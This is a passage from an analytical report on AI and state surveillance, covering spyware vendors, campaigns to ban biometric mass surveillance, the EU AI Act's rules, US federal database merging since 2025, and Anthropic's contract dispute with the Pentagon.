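That resembles the case of a chief executive who keeps hidden control over an AI system sold to an interior ministry. Amnesty complains that governments must accept the industry's assurances without an independent audit, and Forethought wants independent audits of AI models for much the same reason. Digital-rights groups may find auditing suppliers for hidden access more appealing than auditing for secret loyalties, because they already work with victims whose private data could be at stake.

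Suppliers can also have leverage over their customers. According to *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026), Paragon says that Graphite stops working within about 12 hours without updates, but that the company has no technical way of knowing whether a customer is misusing it. An AI company that runs its models on its own servers could cut off a government faster and might also see the misuse. (A later section covers a dispute over an AI supplier's limits on a state customer.) This leverage depends on the product. Sandvik mentions that Russia kept using phone-extraction tools from another firm, Cellebrite, after the company cut it off.

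The comparison with AI systems that find software flaws, such as Claude Mythos, is less exact. Zero-click spyware depends on unfixed flaws, which an AI system could supply. In both cases a few companies decide who gets the capability. But Apple and WhatsApp could use the same AI to find and repair flaws first, so a moratorium on selling it would also hurt defenders, whereas a moratorium on selling Pegasus would not. A government with such a system might also build its own spyware and no longer need NSO or Paragon. Controls on sellers would then not apply, and the main protection would be warrants and limits on government use.

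Poland's former government lost its majority in the 2023 election despite using spyware, and its successor could investigate because courts and prosecutors still functioned. But the known targets of spyware include journalists, opposition politicians, a prosecutor and a member of a parliamentary inquiry, the sort of people Forethought relies on to notice a plot. Yet none of the 11 organisations that signed the Access Now brief works mainly on catastrophic risk from AI.

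## Calls for international bans on biometric mass surveillance

In 2021, campaigners and two United Nations bodies asked governments everywhere to limit remote biometric identification. Such limits would apply more widely than American city bans on police face recognition, which cover only those cities, and would affect cameras, which a moratorium on spyware sales would not.

The calls were not all for the same measure. A ban forbids a use permanently, however accurate the software becomes, and only a change in the law can lift it. A moratorium forbids the use until governments meet stated conditions, such as showing that the software is accurate. Under a conditional rule, police may use the technology whenever they meet certain requirements, such as getting a judge's approval. A city has little reason to install face-recognition cameras under a ban, but under a conditional rule it may install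 them and wait for a case that qualifies.

### The calls of 2021

The Reclaim Your Face coalition, led by the Brussels network EDRi, began with a European Citizens' Initiative. This is a petition that the European Commission must formally consider if a million people sign it. The coalition wanted a law to "permanently end indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that could lead to mass surveillance, according to the European Commission (2021), which registered the petition in January. It closed in August 2022 with 78,092 signatures, by the count in Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*

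Reclaim Your Face's European Citizens' Initiative collected under 8 percent of the million signatures it needed. The coalition's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) points out that all six initiatives that had ever reached a million used targeted advertising on social media, which the coalition refused to do on privacy grounds. It also lists successes elsewhere: Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would flag unusual behaviour, Serbia withdrew a bill to legalise a biometric camera network, and the European Parliament passed a non-binding report calling for a ban. This is the coalition's own account, and some of these decisions might have gone the same way without its campaign.

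In June 2021 six organisations, including Amnesty International, EDRi and Human Rights Watch, drafted Access Now's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies*. They wanted governments and companies to stop using these technologies for mass or discriminatory surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, such as parks, schools, workplaces and stations. The ban would cover police, border and intelligence agencies, and would prevent prosecutors from using the results as evidence.

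The drafters rejected a moratorium because they thought further study would only confirm that such surveillance is incompatible with human rights. They also argued that making the technologies more accurate would "perfect them as instruments of surveillance". Vendors answered objections in Virginia with a better product, but they cannot answer this argument that way. The drafters were too confident, however, in asserting with little evidence that the harm would always vastly outweigh any benefit to public safety.

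More than 200 organisations and individuals signed Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. The list of signatories, last updated in December 2021, includes EPIC and Privacy International but not the ACLU or EFF. No organisation on it works mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. No country appears to have adopted the proposed ban in full.

In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces. Her report *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) recommends that the moratorium last at least until authorities can show that the technology meets privacy standards and has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination, and until they have carried out an earlier set of UN recommendations. Bachelet called for outright bans only on AI that cannot be operated in line with human-rights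 law, such as systems that governments use to score people's social behaviour.

One of Bachelet's main objections was that remote identification stops people from going about their lives unobserved, which discourages protest. Better accuracy would not remove that objection, so the moratorium would protect protesters in the long run only if regulators interpreted the privacy condition strictly. The recommendation is not binding, and police in Britain and elsewhere still use live facial recognition.

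In November the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a broader principle. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) provides that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The provision contains no exceptions, but states apply the recommendation voluntarily. Inter Press Service noted at the time that UNESCO's 193 members included countries known for this kind of surveillance. Because the provision does not define mass surveillance, these countries can endorse the principle and describe their own cameras as targeted.

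### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act made part of these demands binding. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Because of these exceptions, what the EU calls a prohibition works as a conditional rule.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the prohibition applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. Police cannot avoid the rule by slightly delaying the identification.

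They can still record the crowd and run the search the next day. The prohibition also does not apply if the mall's owner runs the cameras for its own security. These uses come under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which require safeguards, and under other laws on personal data. The distinction between live and later searches is one reason Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) has the sceptical subtitle "Much ado about nothing?" A live search lets police stop someone on the spot, but they can still use a later one to identify who attended a protest.

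The exceptions cover three purposes:

- **Victims and missing people.** Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- **Threats to life and terrorism.** Police may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. For a terrorist attack, the threat has to be genuine but only "foreseeable", which is a looser test. A government could stretch this exception by calling its opponents terrorists.
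- **Suspects in serious crimes.** Police may locate or identify someone suspected of an offence on a list in the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years. The list includes murder and rape, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime.

Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They cannot arrest someone based only on a match, and two trained people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

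The rule limits whom police may look for, where and for how long, but even a search for one person involves scanning everyone who passes the cameras. Suppose a judge allows police to look for a kidnapper for a week at a station that 200,000 people pass through each day. The software has to check about 1.4 million faces. If it wrongly matches one in 100,000, it will flag about 14 innocent people.

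The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect in July 2026 and did not change the rule on live identification. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two new prohibitions beside that rule, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

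Digital-rights groups were more worried about the high-risk rules. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, written before the final negotiations, 40 organisations objected that the package would leave people without timely protection from high-risk systems, including biometric identification. The high-risk rules matter because they govern the searches of recorded footage that the prohibition doesn't cover.

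It is too early to say how much the prohibition has changed policing. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that related enforcement under data-protection law has targeted only private-sector uses, particularly by Clearview AI, which built a face database from online photographs. The prohibition's effect may also differ widely between countries, because each decides which exceptions to allow.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The table compares the Act with the two broadest demands of 2021.

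| Use in a public place | Access Now letter | UN moratorium | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police identify protesters live | Banned | Suspended | Illegal unless an exception applies |
| Police search footage of the protest the next day | Banned | Probably suspended | Allowed with safeguards |
| An intelligence agency identifies protesters live | Banned | Suspended | Outside the Act if only for national security |
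| A shop scans all its customers | Banned if it could enable mass surveillance | Unclear | Not covered by this prohibition |

### Surveillance beside catastrophic risks

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, is mainly about the dangers that concern catastrophic-risk groups, unlike the 2021 texts. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, run the campaign. The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable "red lines", meaning bans on certain uses of AI and certain behaviours by AI systems. It warns of engineered pandemics and loss of human control, and also of "systematic human rights violations".

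More than 90 organisations have signed the call. Those concerned with catastrophic risk include Encode, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, signed as an individual. The digital-rights groups are Paradigm Initiative in Africa, the Center for Digital Democracy in the United States and LAPIN in Brazil. Marc Rotenberg, who co-founded EPIC and now runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed. The larger digital-rights organisations, including Access Now, EDRi, the ACLU and EFF, have not. LAPIN seems to be the only organisation that signed both this call and the 2021 letter.

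The Global Call is therefore a joint position, but a very weak one on surveillance. The call does not mention mass surveillance. The campaign's website includes it in a list of possible red lines, alongside self-replicating AI and AI control of nuclear weapons, but the organisers stress that they are not endorsing any particular line. To support the surveillance example, they cite a recommendation by UNESCO's 193 members, without mentioning there that it is voluntary.

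Surveillance seems to have lost ground since the campaign's launch. The organisers held six workshops with officials, researchers and campaigners, and report that the same six risks came up every time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. They treat this as a sign of agreement on what is unacceptable. If they are right, the agreement leaves out mass surveillance, and digital-rights groups have reason to doubt that a treaty based on that agreement would include their demand. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines of the kind the campaign wants.

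The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, give surveillance more prominence. Their declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) identifies three urgent areas: peace and security, human rights, and the environment. It warns of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and then of AI systems "enabling mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties". It does not mention AI escaping human control.

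Its 16 signatories come from both traditions. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the best-known scientists warning about loss of control. Kate Crawford and Marietje Schaake are critics of the power of technology companies, and Cynthia Dwork helped invent differential privacy, a way to limit what a database reveals about any individual. At least seven of the 16 had also signed the Global Call. But the signatories acted as individuals, so the declaration does not commit any digital-rights or catastrophic-risk organisation. It calls for urgent regulation and a more inclusive global dialogue, but does not demand any specific prohibition.

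### Exceptions for national security

One objection to these campaigns is that governments will always exempt national security, and with it the surveillance that matters most. The EU's AI Act partly supports this objection, because an intelligence agency that scans a crowd purely for national security does not need an exception, a judge's approval or an entry in the register.

The EU AI Act's exceptions for police are less of a problem than intelligence agencies' ability to avoid the Act's restrictions altogether. In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high risk*, Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office tells critics that member states cannot negotiate over how they implement the Act. As long as the authorities that approve searches are independent, police cannot legally scan every street indefinitely in the hope of finding someone.

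The organisations behind the 2021 letter reply that a ban should have no such exemption, and they explicitly name intelligence agencies. Bachelet answers that international law already requires any interference with privacy, including by intelligence agencies, to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. This argument is useful in countries where a court or regulator can examine secret programmes, but elsewhere it depends on the government restraining itself.

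Exceptions to a ban also give a government a reason to keep biometric surveillance equipment ready. A leader planning a power grab could declare the opposition a terrorist threat, and would need only a compliant authority to approve the biometric searches. Under a full ban, the leader would first have to buy and install a system, which takes time and is hard to hide. Catastrophic-risk groups therefore have their own reason to prefer a full ban to one with exceptions, even if the police never abuse the exceptions.

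### States that will not sign

Another objection is that the states with the most surveillance will refuse to join. UNESCO's experience suggests that they will sign a text if it is voluntary and vague, so the difficulty is getting them to accept a precise, enforceable rule.

The organisers of the Global Call reply that treaties can work without the largest powers. They cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved without the main military powers. The nuclear example is not encouraging, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

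The reply works better for surveillance than for most other red lines. If one country stops scanning faces in public, its residents benefit immediately, whatever China does. But a country that stops developing dangerous AI is still exposed to dangerous AI developed elsewhere. A small group of willing states could therefore start with a surveillance treaty and benefit from it.

An international ban would help people much less in countries that didn't join it. Bachelet recommended export controls on surveillance technology, and the 2021 letter asked companies and investors to withdraw from the business. But China has its own suppliers, which also export. Huawei supplied the cameras in Belgrade that Serbian campaigners spent two and a half years fighting.

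Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance even among willing states. The organisers of the Global Call suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Face-recognition cameras are harder to inspect than nuclear sites because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the same device may be able to search both live and recorded images. Inspectors would need to see the software, watchlists and search logs, which police and intelligence agencies are usually unwilling to show even to their own parliaments. A complete ban on such systems in public places would be easier to check than a rule with exceptions, because any working system would be a violation.

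## The merging of US federal databases since 2025

People give the government information to pay tax, draw a pension or get health insurance, and a ban on face-recognition cameras does not protect it. American federal agencies hold such records on nearly everyone in the country, and for decades they mostly kept them separate. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has linked some of these records and used the combined data to look for fraud, find immigrants and check voters.

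### Why the records were separate

In the 1960s officials proposed a national data centre that would combine different agencies' records on each person, probably under the person's Social Security number. Public outcry and congressional hearings ended the plan, according to *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (D.D.C. 2026). Watergate and the FBI's covert campaign against political activists then deepened public distrust (Stuessy 2023, *The Privacy Act of 1974*). Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974.

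The act's basic rule is that an agency may not disclose a record about someone, even to another agency, without that person's written permission, unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. An agency must also publish a notice, tell Congress and give the public 30 days to comment before it creates a database that staff search by name or number, or puts an old one to a new use. A 1988 law added that agencies need a written agreement before they compare their computer records. Congress specified that this law did not authorise a national data bank.

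The most flexible exception is "routine use", although the use need not be routine. An agency may disclose a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected", if it has listed that use in its notice. APDU's *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) calls this a "policy escape valve", but stresses that the wording of the notice limits what the agency can do. A benefits agency could easily justify sending a claimant's file to an auditor, but would find it harder to argue that using the file to trace the claimant for deportation is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected.

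Another exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their jobs. Agencies write their own notices and initially decide which staff need which records, and no independent regulator has to approve either. The act therefore depends heavily on officials taking it seriously and on people suing when they don't.

### The order against "information silos"

*Executive Order 14243* (2025), which President Trump signed on 20 March, directs agency heads to give officials whom they or the president choose "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw guidance that hindered sharing. The order also demands "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even where a private contractor holds the data. Those programmes include Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low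 incomes.

These instructions apply only as far as the law allows, so the order did not override the Privacy Act. Its main effect was to make sharing the default inside government, so that officials had to justify withholding a file rather than sharing it. A later president could revoke the order, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced that December, would write it into statute.

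### DOGE at Social Security and other agencies

Before the order, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in practice in its first months, had already begun seeking access to the Treasury's payment systems and the Social Security Administration's databases. The Social Security databases hold people's earnings, bank details and, for disability claims, medical records. A senior Treasury official and the acting head of Social Security both left after disputes over access, and officials more willing to grant it replaced them.

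The administration argued that DOGE members had become employees of each agency and needed the records to detect fraud and modernise old systems. If so, the exception for an agency's own staff gave them access without the consent of the people in the records. Unions and a retirees' group sued over the Social Security data. Judge Ellen Hollander blocked most of the access, finding that DOGE was on "a fishing expedition" based on "little more than suspicion", as quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*. An appeals court voted nine to six against lifting the injunction.

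On 6 June 2025, the Supreme Court lifted an injunction that had limited DOGE's access to Social Security records, over the dissent of its three liberal justices. The brief order let DOGE use the records while the case continued but did not decide whether the access was legal. It was still a large victory for the government, because a later ruling could not make people forget what they had seen or guarantee that every copy was returned.

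Two disclosures then showed the risks of copying data. In August 2025 Charles Borges, Social Security's chief data officer, said in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had put a copy of the agency's master file, covering more than 300 million people, in a cloud system without independent security oversight. The agency replied that the data was secure and that it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, admitting that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states, although Social Security had found no evidence that the group received any data.

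Courts disagreed about DOGE's access to records at other agencies. In June 2025 a judge in New York found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had probably broken the law by opening its records to DOGE. Two months later a divided appeals court threw out a different injunction, which had covered OPM, Treasury and Education Department records. EPIC's suit over the Treasury and OPM records is continuing.

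### Tax addresses for immigration agents

Tax records have a separate, stricter law, which Congress passed in 1976 after President Nixon tried to use tax files against opponents. Many immigrants without legal status file returns, partly because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long assured them it would keep their information confidential.

In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed that the IRS would give taxpayers' addresses to ICE. The acting head of the IRS resigned. The two departments relied on an exception for criminal investigations, under which an agency that already has a suspect's name and address can ask for more information. ICE asked the IRS to check the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS returned addresses for about 47,000 of them.

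Using that exception to find an address is odd, since the requesting agency is supposed to have one already. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by giving ICE addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper one. That same week, in a different case, an appeals court declined to block the agreement. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court considered the agreement as written, while Kollar-Kotelly considered what the IRS had done.

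Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that ICE has also been receiving Medicaid data and airline passengers' details. States sued over the Medicaid data, and a judge in California eventually let ICE use basic details such as addresses, but not health records.

### SAVE and the voter rolls

The merger that affects most citizens involves Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a DHS system built 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Previously, users could look up only one person at a time and needed that person's immigration number, which people born as US citizens do not have. In May 2025, DHS, with DOGE's help, connected SAVE to Social Security's master file and let states upload their entire voter rolls.

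Sauer (2026) describes the new process on the government's behalf in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*. An election office uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE checks whether Social Security records list each person as a living citizen. If they don't, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case still unresolved. If that fails too, the election office has to ask the voter for proof.

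Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, when his parents naturalised. SAVE could not confirm his citizenship, and Texas officials removed him from the voter roll after he missed the deadline in a letter asking for proof (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*). He was reinstated only after he renewed his passport and took it to an election office.

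By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270. The government had not published how many of those flagged were citizens. Even if SAVE failed to confirm only one citizen in 5,000, it would wrongly flag about 13,000 people, nearly half the number flagged.

EPIC and the League of Women Voters sued in September 2025. The government's main defence is a 1996 law that orders DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship, "notwithstanding" other laws on sharing such information. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first declined to block the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. By June 2026, states had cancelled the voter registrations of some of the plaintiffs' members, and she struck the system down. She held that the 1996 law did not displace the Privacy Act or the Social Security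 Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records. DHS had also launched the new SAVE without the required notice, which it published five months later.

DHS had settled an earlier suit by promising the new features to Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, and in July a judge in Florida ordered it to keep that promise. SAVE therefore had the features in those four states only. On 4 September an appeals court voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling, mostly because the government had failed to raise its arguments in time, according to NOTUS's *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database*.

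Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) explains that the majority wanted states to be able to check individual voters before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. The Court's order allows the government to use SAVE while the appeal continues. It also helps the government carry out Trump's March 2026 order for agencies to compile a list of adult citizens in every state, using SAVE and other federal records. Opponents are challenging Trump's order in court.

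### Palantir's contracts

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, sells software that connects a customer's existing databases, so that an official can see everything they hold about one person on one screen. The company does not usually collect or sell personal data itself. ICE has been a customer for more than a decade. In April 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left.

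Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows ICE officers a map of people they might arrest. According to 404 Media, each person has a file and a score for how likely their address is to be current, and some of the addresses come from the federal health department. ICE uses ELITE under its ordinary immigration powers. The contracts give it no new right to other agencies' data, so whether a file in ELITE is legal depends on how ICE obtained the records in it.

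Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans and says that each customer controls its own data. That may well be true, but it is only partly reassuring, because ICE is a customer and can combine any tax, health and travel records it has received, lawfully or not.

### What AI has done so far

Most of this merging is ordinary database work. SAVE compares names and numbers and sends its hardest cases to a human analyst. The IRS compared one list with another. No public evidence shows that DOGE ran AI on the Social Security records.

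There are some documented uses of AI. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE had put Education Department records, including personal details of staff who managed grants, into AI software to look for spending cuts. DHS's own list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarise and translate tips from the public. The list also includes ELITE, which uses AI to extract addresses from documents. (ICE's face-scanning app, covered in an earlier section, is another example.)

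| | Database linking | Documented AI use | What critics fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE at Social Security | Access to records, and a copy of the master file | None | Secret profiling of the whole population |
| Tax agreement | Names matched to addresses | None | Tax files used against opponents |
| SAVE | Voter rolls matched to Social Security and immigration records | None | Automatic removal of voters |
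| Palantir at ICE | Records from several agencies joined for each person | Summarising tips, extracting addresses | Ranking people by their politics or associations |

The last column describes what could happen, and there is no evidence that the government has done any of it with these systems. But the absence of AI is only limited reassurance. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the limit on surveillance has shifted from collecting data to analysing it. Getting agencies to share records took orders, resignations and lawsuits. Adding a language model to an existing database would be much easier, and the public might not find out for months.

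### One person in four files

Suppose an anonymous essay criticises conditions at an immigration detention centre. The writer mentions being born in Honduras, working as a nursing assistant, having a child with epilepsy and flying to Denver for a funeral in the first week of March. An official wants to know who wrote it and correctly guesses that the writer lives in a nearby city with two million adults. The shares below are invented, and the last column assumes that the four facts are unrelated.

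| Clue | Where the record is | Share of adults | People who fit this clue | People expected to fit every clue so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Honduras | Social Security | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nursing assistant | Tax return | 1 in 50 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Child with epilepsy | Medicaid | 1 in 500 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Flew to Denver that week | Passenger records | 1 in 400 | 5,000 | 0.001 |

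Each file alone would leave at least 4,000 people. Together they would almost certainly leave only the writer, since the chance that anyone else fits all four clues is about one in a thousand. In reality the clues would be related. Hondurans, for example, may be more likely than others to work as nursing assistants. Even if that made a coincidental match 100 times more likely, the official would probably have the right person.

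The linked records also form a profile of the writer that includes their address, employer and child's diagnosis. The records might show that the writer's spouse files taxes with a number the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, which suggests that the spouse may lack legal status. An official who wanted the writer to stop could use this information as a threat, even though no agency ever recorded the writer as a critic.

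A programmer could have written this search in 1995. AI would help by picking the clues out of the essay and turning them into a query, and by doing the same for every other critical essay published that week.

The limits that courts have enforced so far would make this harder. The tax agreement covers addresses but not occupations, and ICE may not use Medicaid health records. With only the birthplaces and the flights, the official would find about 25 people who fit and would have to investigate them all.

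### The government's case

The government does lose money through poor records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted about $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. Some data sharing clearly helps. When Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered $31 million in payments to dead people within five months.

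That example supports sharing data, but it also shows how to do so lawfully, because Congress approved sharing one type of record for one purpose and set a time limit. The evidence that fraud investigators needed DOGE's far broader access is weak. Hollander found that the claimed need rested on little more than suspicion. When Social Security introduced new fraud checks on phone claims, an internal review in May 2025 found that two claims out of more than 110,000 were probably fraudulent.

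The government's argument on immigration is mainly legal. Congress told DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship, and states must keep their voter rolls accurate. The old SAVE could not answer most questions about people born in the United States. Judge Gregory Katsas, who dissented from the appeals court's decision in September, thought the new system was probably lawful, so the argument is serious and may still succeed.

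Noncitizen voting does not appear common enough to justify a citizenship database covering most of the population. Even if every flag from the new SAVE were correct, noncitizens would make up less than 0.05 percent of the voters it checked. In Minnesota, federal agents obtained records on about 130 people suspected of illegal voting, but only one case was referred for prosecution, according to *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026). More than one noncitizen may have voted, since prosecutors need more than proof that a voter was not a citizen.

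Sauer also argues that sharing data within the government injures nobody, and that any harm to voters comes from the states. If the first point were right, the Privacy Act would protect very little, because one of its main purposes was to restrict what agencies share with each other. The second point is formally correct, since SAVE never removes anyone from a voter roll, but that distinction would have made little difference to Nel.

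### What catastrophic-risk groups made of it

Catastrophic-risk writers seem to have published little about these mergers, but their theories apply quite directly. Forethought describes a slower route to a coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power. Separate databases were one such check, because a president who wanted to assemble a file on a critic needed the cooperation of several agencies, and officials in any of them could refuse or leak.

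The events of 2025 tested that check. Officials at the Treasury, Social Security and the IRS objected and were replaced within days or weeks by people who did not. This did not require AI, although replacing officials with loyal AI would remove even the delay and the bad publicity. Borges's complaint had a more lasting effect because the public and the courts learned something from it that they could not otherwise have known.

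Catastrophic-risk groups have played no visible part in the litigation. The plaintiffs challenging SAVE were EPIC and the League of Women Voters, and EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database* lists their lawyers as Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Democracy Forward and the Fair Elections Center. Unions brought most of the cases against DOGE. These organisations have members whose records the government used, which gave them a basis for suing that a research institute lacks.

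The need for an injured member does not fully explain the absence, because outside groups can file supporting briefs without one, and the appeals court accepted several in the SAVE case. A more likely reason is that the groups specialise in advanced AI, and these systems contain very little of it. By their own reasoning, however, intervening would be most useful while that is still the case. A court can still order an agency to disconnect two databases, but that would be harder once officials relied on an AI system built on them.

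## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

Federal agencies merged their databases in 2025 with very little AI. Early the next year, the Pentagon got into a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over the use of its far more capable Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal work, and two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

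### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they were never allowed to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

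These limits existed only as contract terms. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what users ask, alter the model or switch it off. If an analyst had broken the terms, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. A spyware firm whose product needs constant updates has more control over its customers.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this general policy with a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

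On weapons, Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough and offered to help improve them. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended. Its main objection, which chief executive Dario Amodei raised with the Pentagon, was that existing law did not address the ways AI had changed what surveillance could do.

Amodei had made a broader version of this argument that January in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That is close to what catastrophic-risk groups mean by an AI-enabled power grab, so the contract negotiation involved one of their main fears.

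### The ultimatum and the blacklist

American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the negotiations harder. An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to Claude being used that way.

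Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. It also pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a security risk and the other that it is essential to national security.

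On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts.

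The formal decision, dated 3 March, was narrower. It relied on two laws and excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Talks continued, and on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The wording it first published allowed use for all lawful purposes and listed laws that the Pentagon would follow when handling private information, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA. The list added little, since those laws already bind the Pentagon.

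After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement within days. The new wording bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including tracking them with commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

The reference to commercial data matters because this issue seems to have been the hardest point in Anthropic's own talks. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. He also dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the contract, but the amended wording does have gaps. It begins by tying the limit to existing law, so a government lawyer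 could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. An analyst could also say that any surveillance of Americans was an unintended result of looking for foreigners.

The table shows how the three sets of terms would probably apply to particular uses.

| Use | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy phone locations near an American protest and trace everyone home | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Forbidden as mass surveillance | Forbidden if deliberate |
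| Read Americans' emails to a foreign target | Allowed under Section 702 | Probably allowed as foreign intelligence | Probably allowed as foreign intelligence |
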